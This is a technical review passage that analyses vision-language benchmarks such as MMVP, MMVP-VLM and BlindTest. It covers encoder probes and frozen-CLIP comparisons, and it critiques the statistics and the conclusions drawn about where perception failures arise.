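| EVA01 ViT-g/14 | 224 | 1.14B | 78.5% | 23.0% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 0.43B | 79.2% | 23.7% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 224 | 0.99B | 80.6% | 25.2% |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 224 | 5.04B | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 378 | 0.99B | 84.4% | 34.8% |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 384 | 0.88B | 83.1% | 37.0% |
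| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 224 | 0.88B | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 224 | 0.99B | 83.4% | 39.3% |

Higher resolution added less than a point to the score of OpenAI's encoder, and SigLIP and DFN did slightly worse with larger images. EVA02 is more than five times as large as SigLIP but scored lower. DFN ViT-H/14 scored 14 points higher than MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 at the same size and resolution, so the choice of training data or recipe seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

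Further training has improved OpenAI's ViT-L/14 slightly. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* describes a method that does this with the text encoder frozen. The resulting model averaged 24.2% on the 135 pairs, or about 33 pairs, compared with 26 for the original encoder. A rival method averaged 19.0% with the same data.

### Whether the image encoder is at fault in MMVP-VLM

An encoder can fail MMVP-VLM for a reason that has nothing to do with images. Let x₁ and x₂ be the vectors of the two images, and t₁ and t₂ those of the two descriptions. To match both correctly, CLIP needs

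x₁·t₁ > x₁·t₂ and x₂·t₂ > x₂·t₁

Adding the two conditions and rearranging gives

(x₁ − x₂)·(t₁ − t₂) > 0

To match two images to their descriptions, CLIP must give the images different vectors and the descriptions different vectors, and the two differences must point in roughly the same direction. If the text encoder gives "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" the same vector, CLIP fails the pair even when its image vectors perfectly encode which way the dog faces.

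MMVP-VLM measures how well CLIP matches images with captions, so it is a poor guide to how much CLIP's image encoder retains. Some of the low scores may come from the text encoder, which the 2023 study had already found confuses spatial and numerical differences. Orientation, position and counting are among the patterns with the lowest scores. LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder, so it does not inherit failures that begin there.

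### The correlation between CLIP and the multimodal models

The main evidence for the causal claim is a correlation between CLIP's scores and the multimodal models' scores across the nine patterns of MMVP questions. Tong and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-family encoders, and concluded that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the multimodal models.

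However, a correlation across nine patterns is imprecise. Fisher's method gives a rough confidence interval by converting the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.41 for nine patterns. For r = 0.7, z is 0.87 and its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 1.67, which converts back to a correlation between 0.07 and 0.93. The table applies the same calculation to the reported values.

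| Model | Correlation with CLIP | 95% interval | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.97 | CLIP |
| Bard | 0.79 | 0.26 to 0.95 | Not disclosed |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.94 | Not disclosed |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.93 | CLIP family |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 | −0.45 to 0.81 | Not disclosed |

The correlation of 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 is fairly reliable. The true correlation may be higher, because noise in each pattern's score usually pulls a correlation towards zero. The InstructBLIP data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very close one.

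The correlations also do not match what is known about the models' encoders. Bard's is higher than InstructBLIP's, although nobody outside Google has confirmed what encoder Bard used. Tong and colleagues read this as a sign that CLIP's limitations affect some closed models too. A simpler possibility is that some patterns are harder than others for almost any vision system. Reading small text is harder than naming a colour, so two systems with nothing in common would both score low on text and high on colour, and their scores would correlate across patterns. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing whether models without a CLIP-family encoder correlate with CLIP less strongly than models with one.

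The comparison also does not show that the models fail on the same images. If CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 each got a random five of the 15 orientation pairs right, they would have identical scores for the pattern but share fewer than two correct pairs on average.

### What selecting the pairs by CLIP does to the results

MMVP includes only image pairs that CLIP encodes as similar and DINOv2 encodes as different. This selection is a sensible way to collect errors, but it limits what readers can infer from the scores.

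The benchmark does not measure how common such errors are. ImageNet's training set alone has about 1.3 million images, which form more than 800 billion possible pairs. People then chose some of the pairs that passed both thresholds and wrote questions about them. LLaVA-1.5's failure on three quarters of the chosen pairs does not mean that it would fail on three quarters of ordinary questions about which way a dog is facing.

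Choosing test pairs because one encoder confuses them also distorts comparisons between encoders. If two equally good encoders, A and B, each confuse 1% of all image pairs and their errors are independent, then on a thousand pairs that A confuses, A fails on all thousand and B fails on about ten. Real encoders make related errors, so the distortion would be smaller, but it would still make A look worse.

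MMVP-VLM uses image pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encodes alike and DINOv2 encodes differently. ViT-L/14 came last of the ten encoders tested, and its 336-pixel version came second to last. Some of the 20-point gap between ViT-L/14 and DFN may reflect a real improvement, and some may arise because the pairs weren't selected for DFN's errors. The selection also favours DINOv2. A search for images that DINOv2 encodes alike and CLIP doesn't would produce a benchmark on which DINOv2 did badly.

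MMVP also lacks a control group. Showing that similar CLIP embeddings make a question harder would require a second set of image pairs with the same kinds of question, such as whether a dog faces left or right, but with clearly different embeddings. If LLaVA-1.5 did much better on that set, the encoder would be a likely cause of its errors on MMVP, but if it did equally badly, the similarity of the embeddings would not explain those errors. The text study did have a baseline, though its random captions differed from the MultiMon pairs in more than their CLIP similarity.

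Other results in *Eyes Wide Shut?* give more direct but mixed evidence about the cause. Adding DINOv2's vectors to LLaVA raised its MMVP score, as one would expect if CLIP's vectors lacked needed information. But with the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder, the original LLaVA scored 6.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, so some of the original's errors must have had a cause outside the encoder.

### Scores since 2023

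The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest because newer models do much better on MMVP. The size of the improvement is hard to establish, since later results often give the share of single questions answered correctly instead of pair accuracy. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results from other publications, mixes the two measures. Its page *Multimodal Visual Pattern Understanding on MMVP* ranks a score of 80.33% from December 2025 in the same column as a pair accuracy of 31.3% for a version of LLaVA-1.5.

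Arithmetic can sometimes show whether a score counts questions or pairs. Wizwand's *vision understanding* lists GPT-5 at 86.33%, which matches 259 of 300 questions but no whole number of pairs out of 150. GPT-5 therefore missed 41 questions. Its pair accuracy would be 72.7% if each miss was in a different pair, and 86.0% if as many misses as possible shared pairs. The same reasoning applies to the score for Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B in Wizwand's *Vision-centric Reasoning on MMVP*. The table gives the reported figures, with a range wherever the pair accuracy comes from this calculation.

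| Model | Date of result | Single questions | Pair accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | – | 24.7% | Tong and colleagues |
| GPT-4V | 2023 | – | 38.7% | Tong and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Jul 2026 | 69.00% | 41.33% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dec 2025 | 77.67% | 55.3% to 77.3% | Wizwand |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | Nov 2025 | 78.33% | 56.7% to 78.0% | Wizwand |
| Model trained with GRPO-CARE | Dec 2025 | 80.33% | 60.7% to 80.0% | Wizwand |
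| GPT-5 | 2026 | 86.33% | 72.7% to 86.0% | Wizwand |
| Four human volunteers | 2023 | 95.7% | 91.4% to 95.7% | Tong and colleagues |

Each model's pair accuracy is probably closer to the lower end of its range. Qwen2-VL-7B's 93 missed questions were spread over 88 pairs, so it rarely missed both questions in a pair. If GPT-5's errors are spread in the same way, its pair accuracy is about 74%. That would be nearly double GPT-4V's score in 2023 but still at least 17 points below the volunteers' score.

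The GPT-5 figure may be unreliable. Wizwand's *visual reasoning* lists GPT-4o, a much older model, at 86.3% on the same benchmark. The two models could have scored the same, but one of the entries may be mislabeled. The questions have also been public since January 2024, so later models may have been trained on them.

Even if the scores are accurate, the improvement could have come from better encoders or from better use of what the encoders already provided. Qwen2.5-VL has an encoder designed by Alibaba and was trained on far more data than LLaVA-1.5, so both could have contributed. Nguyen and colleagues raised the pair accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 18.67% to 26.00% without changing its weights. They had a second multimodal model check its answers and prompt it with emotional feedback to reconsider the doubtful ones. LLaVA-1.5 may have made better use of its own image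 vectors on the second attempt, but the checking model also received the image and chose the final answer, so some of the gain may have come from that model's encoder.

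## Counting overlapping shapes and line crossings

MMVP includes only image pairs that CLIP confuses, so it is hard to separate the models' weaknesses from the effects of the selection. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) instead tested models on BlindTest, a benchmark of simple drawings of lines, circles and squares. A program generates the drawings, so no encoder influences which images go into the test. Four leading closed models made many errors on questions that, according to the researchers, a five-year-old could answer.

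In July 2024 the researchers compared the models to a short-sighted person. By March 2025 they had examined the encoders of two open-weight models and attributed the failures to the language model instead.

### The seven tasks

Multimodal models already did well on eye charts, which show single, widely spaced symbols. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues therefore designed tasks in which familiar shapes touch, overlap or lie close together. They also wanted questions that a model could not answer from memory or from the wording alone. They worded each question in two ways and varied the line thickness and, in most tasks, the image size.

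| Task | What the program draws | Possible answers | Images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | A blue and a red line, each bending once, through points at random heights | 0 to 2 crossings | 1,800 | 33.3% |
| Two circles | Two equal filled circles, from overlapping by a quarter of their diameter to half a diameter apart | Yes or no | 768 | 50% |
| Circled letter | A red oval around one letter of "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" or a random string | The letter | 312 | 5.8% |
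| Overlapping shapes | Interlocking circles or pentagons in two rows, like the Olympic rings | 5 to 9 shapes | 480 | 20% |
| Nested squares | Squares placed at random inside one another, each 75% as wide as the last | 2 to 5 squares | 120 | 25% |
| Grid | A table with empty cells or one word in each cell | 3 to 10 rows and columns | 264 | 4.5% |
| Coloured paths | A map of four stations joined by winding paths, each in one colour | 1 to 3 paths between two stations | 180 | 33.3% |

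The image counts come from the appendix of the revised paper. In the main text of the version for the 2024 Asian Conference on Computer Vision, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues give 1,248 images for the circled-letter task. For the two-circle task, they write 3 × 224 = 768, but the product is 672. The appendix lists 256 images at each of three sizes, which makes 768.

In the line task, each line passes through three points, at the left edge, the middle and the right edge of the image. The program picks their heights from an invisible grid of 12 rows and keeps 600 images for each number of crossings. For the maps, it divides the image into an 18 by 18 grid and extends each path one cell at a time, choosing the direction at random. One, two or three paths leave every station, and the model must count the paths between two named stations.

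The smallest circles in the smallest images are about 55 pixels wide, and the narrowest gap between circles is 5% of that, or just under three pixels. A person can still see such a gap, but an encoder that cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels may have to record the gap's narrowest point inside a single vector.

### What the four closed models scored

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the scores from the revised paper, which reports circles and pentagons separately.

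| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 41.6% | 66.9% | 43.4% | 75.4% |
| Two circles | 75.9% | 93.6% | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| Circled letter | 74.2% | 83.3% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Overlapping circles | 41.3% | 20.3% | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| Overlapping pentagons | 20.2% | 24.2% | 1.9% | 77.7% |
| Nested squares | 55.8% | 87.1% | 65.0% | 92.1% |
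| Grid | 39.6% | 39.4% | 36.2% | 74.3% |
| Coloured paths | 53.2% | 53.1% | 31.1% | 58.2% |
| Mean | 50.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% | 77.8% |

The four models averaged 58.1%. Guessing would give 24%, and the researchers expect people to score 100%. The mean weights all eight rows equally, so the overlapping-shapes task counts twice. If it counted once, Gemini 1.5 Pro would average 63.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would average 78.7%.

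The 50% chance level is also too low a baseline for the two-circle task. The circles are apart in ten of the sixteen spacings and touch without overlapping in one more, so a model that always answered "no" would be right on 68.8% of the questions about overlapping and 62.5% of those about touching, or 65.6% overall. GPT-4o scored 75.9%, only about ten points higher.

No model got a perfect score on any task, but the models did not all make the same mistakes. Scores on line crossings ranged from 41.6% to 75.4%. Scores on pentagons ranged from 1.9% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic made both models, and the versions tested are dated four months apart. Neither model's encoder is public, so the improvement could have come from the encoder, the language model or the training data.

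The harder shape to count varied by model. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet did much better on circles than on pentagons, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on pentagons. Claude 3 Sonnet's score of 1.9% is far below the 20% expected from guessing because it tended to count too few shapes. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" almost every time, so nearly all its correct answers on circles came from images with exactly five.

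When circles barely overlapped or were barely apart, GPT-4o leaned towards answering that they overlapped and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards answering that they did not. When the circles overlapped by 5% of their diameter, GPT-4o answered correctly 97% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%. When a gap of 5% separated them, GPT-4o was right 18% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82%. These opposite leanings do not rule out a shared weakness, because both models might have been equally poor at distinguishing the two cases and differed only in which answer they favoured.

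### What made the drawings harder

The conference version attributes many errors to closeness. On line crossings, this explanation fits Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose accuracy rose from 38% and 19%, respectively, on the closest pairs of lines to 100% on the most widely separated. GPT-4o, however, scored 32% on the closest pairs and 29% on the most widely separated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed between 69% and 86% at every distance except the largest, where it reached 100%.

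Fine detail doesn't explain the grid results well either. Putting one word in each cell of the same kinds of grid raised the four models' average from 34.4% to 60.3%. GPT-4o went from 26.1% to 53.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 59.8% to 88.7%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the models' training data includes few empty tables, since tables in documents usually contain text. The words also make the cells distinguishable, which may help a model track which ones it has counted.

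Larger images made little difference in most tasks, but this doesn't rule out a limit on visual detail. The shapes grow with the image, so if software then shrinks every image to one size, as it does for LLaVA-1.5, the encoder receives nearly the same pixels each time. GPT-4o can process a large image in tiles of 512 pixels, so some of the extra detail may have reached its encoder.

When asked to name the circled letter, the models could read the whole word correctly and still name the wrong letter, often a neighbouring one. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes mistook the oval for part of the letter and answered "@" for a circled "a". On average, the models did better on the two English words than on the random string, which suggests that knowing the word helped them guess.

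### Moving the shapes apart

To test how much crowding mattered, the researchers drew easier versions of three tasks. They moved the overlapping shapes apart, put up to three spaces between the letters of a word, and made the coloured paths straighter. The results appear in the revised paper and in a shorter workshop paper, *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues). The table compares the original drawings with the easiest versions.

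| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, moved apart | 41% to 66% | 20% to 51% | 30% to 96% | 66% to 100% |
| Pentagons, moved apart | 20% to 42% | 24% to 67% | 2% to 93% | 78% to 100% |
| Circled letter, three extra spaces | 74% to 87% | 83% to 90% | 72% to 92% | 88% to 95% |
| Coloured paths, straighter | 53% to 55% | 53% to 60% | 31% to 45% | 58% to 85% |

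Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed very little extra spacing to count the circles. It reached 100% in the fourth of nine layouts, which is also the first with no overlapping circles, going by the stated dimensions. It scored 97% in the third, where the circles still overlap slightly, so most of its original errors seem to come from heavy overlap.

The two Claude models reached the near-100% accuracy that the workshop paper's abstract reports when there is much more space between the shapes. But even in the widest layout, where half a diameter separates the circles in each row, GPT-4o miscounted the circles in a third of the images and Gemini 1.5 Pro in about half. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 20% in the fifth layout before it recovered. Overlap cannot be the whole reason for these two models' errors, because many remained without it.

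Adding spaces between letters removed many of the confusions between neighbouring letters, but some other errors remained. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues examined the 40 mistakes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still made with three spaces. In 12 the model chose a neighbouring letter, in 13 it treated the oval as part of the letter, and in 15 it answered "g" instead of "q", which is an error in recognising the letter itself.

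In the original maps, a path continued straight ahead with a probability of 0.33 at each step. Raising this to 0.9 produced fewer turns and intersections. On maps with three paths from each station, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 23% to 86%. GPT-4o improved from 74% to 95% on maps with one path, but fell from 53% to 40% on maps with two.

The results show that the Claude models, at least, understood the question and could count to nine, but not whether the errors come from the encoder or the language model. Crowding could blur the shapes together in the encoder's vectors, or it could leave the vectors accurate but harder for the language model to interpret.

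### Prompting, reasoning and newer models

Changing the prompt did not help. On an earlier set of two-circle images, adding two worked examples lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 91.7% to 77.9% and GPT-4o's from 72.7% to 68.0%. Asking the models to describe the image before answering lowered their scores to 90.5% and 65.6%, respectively.

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code that redrew samples from each task. Its drawings often had the wrong number of shapes or crossings, or showed touching circles as separate. The model therefore made the same kinds of mistakes when it didn't have to give a number or a yes-or-no answer.

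Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking scored 71.6%, against 72.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alibaba's QVQ scored 42.5%, against 54.1% for Qwen2-VL-72B.

The two Gemini versions differ more on some tasks than on average. The reasoning version scored higher on the two-circle task (88.2% against 81.0%), pentagons (57.1% against 44.2%) and grids (70.5% against 66.9%), and lower on every other task, including line crossings (77.5% against 85.4%).

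Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that Flash-Thinking's intermediate steps contained only text. If the model had misread a gap between two circles, further reasoning from that misreading would not necessarily correct it. The result does not extend to models that can crop and enlarge part of an image while they work. Enlarging a narrow gap would spread it over more patches, so the encoder could record a gap it had missed before.

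Without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 14 points higher on average than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores rose from 20.3% to 55.6% on overlapping circles and from 39.4% to 66.9% on grids, but fell from 93.6% to 81.0% on the two-circles task. The table shows the best score on each task among the 16 models in the revised paper.

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 85.4% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
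| Two circles | 93.6% | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Circled letter | 87.9% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Overlapping circles | 66.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Overlapping pentagons | 77.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Nested squares | 96.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Grid | 74.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Coloured paths | 71.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

None of these models solved a task completely, though scores on nested squares were close to perfect. The models are now well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. MMVP scores rose considerably between GPT-4V and GPT-5, so BlindTest scores may have risen too.

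A high BlindTest score from a newer model would not necessarily mean that it perceives images better. The code that generates the test images is public, so a developer could train a model on any number of similar drawings, and that model might still misread a real map. A model that used image tools would also have an easier task than the models in the table, which had to answer from the image as they received it.

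### Testing the encoders directly

The researchers could not access the closed models' encoders, so they tested eight open-weight models on BlindTest. The best, a 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, averaged 45.9%, about the same as Claude 3 Sonnet.

For a closer look, they chose two of the smallest models, LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters, with a SigLIP encoder) and Phi-3.5-vision (4.2 billion parameters, with a CLIP encoder). They reasoned that if the encoders of such small models retained the necessary information, those of larger models probably would too.

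The researchers trained linear probes on two tasks, the two circles and the line crossings. They generated 11,100 new images for the circles and 6,300 for the line crossings, and set aside 10% and 15% of them, respectively, for the final test. For each image, they averaged the frozen encoder's patch tokens into a single vector. The line-crossing task has three possible answers, so its probe computes a weighted sum for each answer and chooses the highest. They then repeated the procedure with the connector's output vectors, which are the ones the language model receives.

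| Model | Encoder | Task | Probe before connector | Probe after connector | Full model on BlindTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | SigLIP | Line crossings | 99.47% | 99.58% | 33.14% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | SigLIP | Two circles | 99.82% | 99.73% | 73.21% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | CLIP | Line crossings | 100% | 100% | 37.78% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | CLIP | Two circles | 100% | 100% | 83.63% |

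The paper is inconsistent about which encoder goes with which row of its results table. The table's caption pairs LLaVA-OneVision with CLIP and Phi-3.5-vision with SigLIP, and the discussion of the results also attributes the 99.47% to CLIP. The description of the models reverses these pairings, and two other details support that description.

The full-model scores of 33.14% and 73.21% match LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B in the main results, and 37.78% and 83.63% match Phi-3.5-vision. The appendix lists 1,152-number vectors for LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, the same size as in the 400-million-parameter SigLIP, and 1,024-number vectors for Phi-3.5-vision's, the same size as in LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder. The caption has therefore swapped the two encoders. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, since both encoders did almost perfectly.

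LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B counted line crossings no better than chance, although a simple classifier could get the answer almost every time from the same vectors that the language model received. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language model receives enough information to answer correctly but fails to use it.

### How much the probe shows

The result is more convincing because the probe used the average of the patch tokens. Averaging discards most of the information about where things are, so the probe had less information than the language model. The average could still contain an accidental clue, such as the total coloured area, which shrinks when circles overlap. But for circles of equal size, an overlap of 5% hides less than 1% of that area, so the clue would be weak when circle sizes vary.

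The researchers also trained a probe only on circles that overlapped by 5% or had a gap of 5%. It got 100% on such images and on circles that overlapped by 25% or had a gap of 25%. A probe trained on the easier 25% images did much worse on the 5% ones. Line crossings showed a similar but weaker asymmetry. Accuracy fell by 24% when a probe trained on closely spaced lines was tested on widely spaced ones, and by 39% in the other direction.

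This asymmetry suggests one way a readout failure could arise. If most of the drawings in a language model's training show shapes that are clearly separate or clearly overlapping, the model can learn to read the encoder's vectors in a way that works for those drawings but fails for narrow gaps, even when the encoder has recorded the gap. The probe experiment does not test this explanation, because nobody compared the language models' training images with the drawings in BlindTest.

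The comparison between the probe and the full model is also uneven, because the researchers trained the probe on thousands of drawings just like those in the test, and the full model had no such training.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tried to teach the task to a full model, with poor results. They fine-tuned Bunny, an open-weight model with an 8-billion-parameter language model, on between 10,000 and 100,000 drawings of two circles, split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers. Accuracy on questions about overlapping rose from 17.1% to 36.8% in the best version, which answered correctly whenever the circles overlapped but failed on most images with a gap. The version trained on 50,000 drawings gave no answers.

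This could mean that language models have trouble learning to read the gap from the encoder's vectors, but it could equally mean that the training was faulty. The error on the training images was close to zero, so the model had fitted those images without learning a general rule. Its score before fine-tuning was also far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no, which suggests that something besides poor vision was wrong.

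The researchers did not probe five of the seven tasks: the circled letter, overlapping shapes, nested squares, grids and coloured paths. Yet the heading of their probe section describes the encoders as able to extract enough information to solve BlindTest as a whole. The two tasks they did probe have the fewest possible answers and, in their judgement, the simplest images. Counting nine interlocking pentagons or following a path across a map requires combining details from many parts of an image, so an encoder might handle two circles well but not these tasks.

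A probe of the same design might not show whether the encoder keeps the information needed for the other tasks. Averaging the patch tokens could destroy the information needed to follow a path between stations, so a low score would not prove that the encoder had lost it. A fairer test would give the classifier all the patch tokens and their positions.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other models. The researchers expect it to hold for most multimodal models, because CLIP and SigLIP are the two most common encoders, and probably for commercial models too. But both probed models have small language models, and LLaVA-OneVision's BlindTest average rises from 18.8% to 45.9% between its smallest and largest versions.

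### How the diagnosis changed

The abstract of the first version of "Vision language models are blind", from July 2024, compared the models' vision at best to that of "a person with myopia seeing fine details as blurry" and at worst to that of a blind person making educated guesses. The conclusion suggested that the problem might lie in late fusion, in which a separate encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the question. This version did not yet use the terms consistently, since an earlier passage blamed early fusion, which the conclusion recommended as a possible solution.

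The abstract of the conference version omits the comparison with myopia. In that version, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that encoders trained mostly on natural images may not capture the exact size and position of shapes on a white background. They also develop the argument about late fusion, suggesting that an encoder given a question about the gap between two circles might extract more accurate information about that part of the image.

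The probe results are evidence against both explanations, at least for the two tasks and two models tested. The encoders produced their vectors without access to the question, and a linear classifier could still recover the answer from them. The March 2025 revision accordingly attributes the failures to the language model. One remark in its appendix still reflects the older view, suggesting that better prompts fail because the models understand the questions but have a limited ability to "see".

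### Whether "blind" is the right word

Simon Willison (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, a short blog post named after the paper, called the failures interesting and said it was useful to identify tasks that models struggle with, but he disliked the paper's title and its comparison with poor eyesight. He didn't think that trouble with intersecting shapes and counting justified calling the models "blind", just as a language model's inability to count letters doesn't make it useless.

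The scores support him on the main point, since a blind model could not read every letter of "Subdermatoglyphic" from an image or judge with 93.6% accuracy whether two circles overlap. Still, the weaknesses can matter outside the benchmark. In the researchers' examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the wrong stations on a Seoul subway route, and GPT-4o wrongly reports that two New York streets intersect on a map. These individual examples don't show how often such errors occur.

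Willison was also surprised that the researchers left out Claude 3 Opus, which is larger than Claude 3 Sonnet. According to the conference version, they started with Opus and replaced it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more accurate on BlindTest and cost a fifth as much.

The probes later strengthened his objection to the title, because they found the visual information intact in both encoders examined. The researchers kept the title in March 2025 but added a subtitle, *Failing to translate detailed visual features into words*, which fits the evidence from those two models better.

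## One frozen CLIP encoder read by different models

Researchers can find out what an encoder keeps by using linear probes or by comparing systems that share it. If CLIP gets a question wrong but a multimodal model with the same frozen encoder reliably gets it right, the encoder must have kept the necessary detail.

Li and colleagues made this comparison in a paper that first appeared in November 2024, using OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. They tested CLIP itself and three multimodal models that use its encoder with frozen weights: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Phi-3-V (3.8 billion) and LLaMA-3-V (8 billion). Researchers at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built the last two by connecting language models from Microsoft and Meta to the CLIP encoder. Phi-3-V is therefore a different model from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, which was tested in the BlindTest probes.

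The three models start from the same patch tokens, so any difference between their scores must come from the connector, the language model or the training.

### Scoring by the probability of "Yes"

CLIP produces a similarity score for an image and a caption, while LLaVA writes text. To compare them, Li and colleagues asked each multimodal model to answer yes or no to whether the picture shows what the caption describes, and used the probability the model assigned to "Yes" as its score. The caption with the higher probability counts as the model's choice.

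Suppose a photograph shows a mug to the left of a plate, and LLaVA assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.81 for the correct caption and 0.78 for "a mug to the right of a plate". This counts as correct, even though a user who asked both questions would probably get "yes" twice. The method can therefore detect a small effect of the image that doesn't change the written answer. Li and colleagues also scored written answers as a check.

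### Left and right

For spatial questions, Li and colleagues used What'sUp, an existing benchmark of 820 photographs of household objects. Each combination of two objects appears in four arrangements: left, right, on and under in subset A, and left, right, in front and behind in subset B. Knowing that cups usually stand on tables therefore doesn't help a model. They split each set of four photographs into two pairs, such as left and right, and measured pair accuracy.

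| Model | Scoring | A: left/right | A: on/under | B: left/right | B: front/behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Similarity | 1.9% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | "Yes" | 93.2% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 52.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Written | 98.1% | 60.2% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Phi-3-V | "Yes" | 95.1% | 58.3% | 100% | 26.5% |
| Phi-3-V | Written | 100% | 70.9% | 100% | 13.7% |
| LLaMA-3-V | "Yes" | 96.1% | 64.1% | 100% | 47.1% |
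| LLaMA-3-V | Written | 80.6% | 20.4% | 46.1% | 41.2% |

All three multimodal models can tell left from right almost perfectly under at least one scoring method, so CLIP's encoder captures the difference in these photographs.

On the front/behind pairs, LLaVA-1.5 gets 97.1% right in writing and Phi-3-V gets 13.7%, although both use the same frozen encoder. Phi-3-V's errors on these pairs are therefore mostly readout failures. LLaVA-1.5 scores only 52.9% on the same photographs when the question asks for a yes or no, so the form of the question can also keep a model from using information it has.

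The written scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept the prompt wordings that worked best. LLaVA-1.5, for example, did badly on the on/under pairs when the prompt ended with "Answer on or under".

CLIP scored only 1.9% because it usually chose the same caption for both photographs, and the two published accuracies are enough to work out how often. Let I be the share of single photographs that a model gets right, P the share of pairs with both right, and R the share with both wrong, meaning that the model swapped the two captions. Then

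R = P + 1 − 2I

For CLIP on the left/right pairs of subset A, I is 49.0% and P is 1.9%, so R is 3.9%. These percentages fit a set of 103 pairs in which CLIP got two right, swapped the captions in four, and chose the same caption for both photographs in 97.

By the same calculation, CLIP does better on other subsets. On the on/under pairs, it answered 61.7% of individual photographs correctly, which works out at 24 pairs right and none swapped. Guessing would get about 26 pairs right and swap about 26. On the left/right pairs of subset B, CLIP got 11 right and swapped one. Its global embedding evidently holds some information about position, but a preference for one caption usually outweighs it.

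### Results on the CLIP-blind pairs

Li and colleagues also ran the models on MMVP, a set of image pairs that Tong and colleagues had selected because their CLIP embeddings were similar. CLIP scored 14.0%, Phi-3-V 30.7%, LLaVA-1.5 36.0% and LLaMA-3-V 50.0%.

These figures are not comparable with those from the original benchmark, such as GPT-4V's 38.7%. CLIP cannot answer questions, so Li and colleagues rewrote the questions as captions. They also corrected some labels, used the probability of "Yes" as the score, and had each model choose an image for each caption instead of an answer for each image. This method does not penalise a model that favours "left" whatever the picture shows, because the model compares two images against the same caption. On the original benchmark, that bias causes many of LLaVA-1.5's failures.

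When LLaVA-1.5 answered the original questions in writing, it scored 25.3%, about the same as guessing. A different way of choosing its output words raised this to 31.3% with the encoder unchanged. In the 25.3% run, it got both questions right in 38 pairs and answered 61.7% of the 300 individual questions correctly, which means it got both wrong in only three pairs. So when it gave different answers to the two images, it nearly always matched them to the correct images, which a guessing model would not do. This suggests that the visible difference reaches LLaVA's language model for at least some of the CLIP-blind pairs.

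The pairs were selected to be hard for CLIP, so its 14.0% is a weak baseline, and comparing the three multimodal models with one another is fairer. Of the 150 pairs, Phi-3-V got 46 right, LLaVA-1.5 got 54 and LLaMA-3-V got 75. Phi-3-V's score could be luck, since guessing would be expected to get 37.5 pairs right. The lowest and highest scores differ by 29 pairs, even though the three models use identical encoder weights.

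LLaMA-3-V still failed half of these pairs. If it recognised the difference in a share k of the pairs and guessed on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.5, so k is one third. This model of guessing is crude, but it suggests that LLaMA-3-V recognised the difference in fewer pairs than its 50% score implies. The experiment can't show whether the encoder lost the detail in the other pairs or the language model ignored it.

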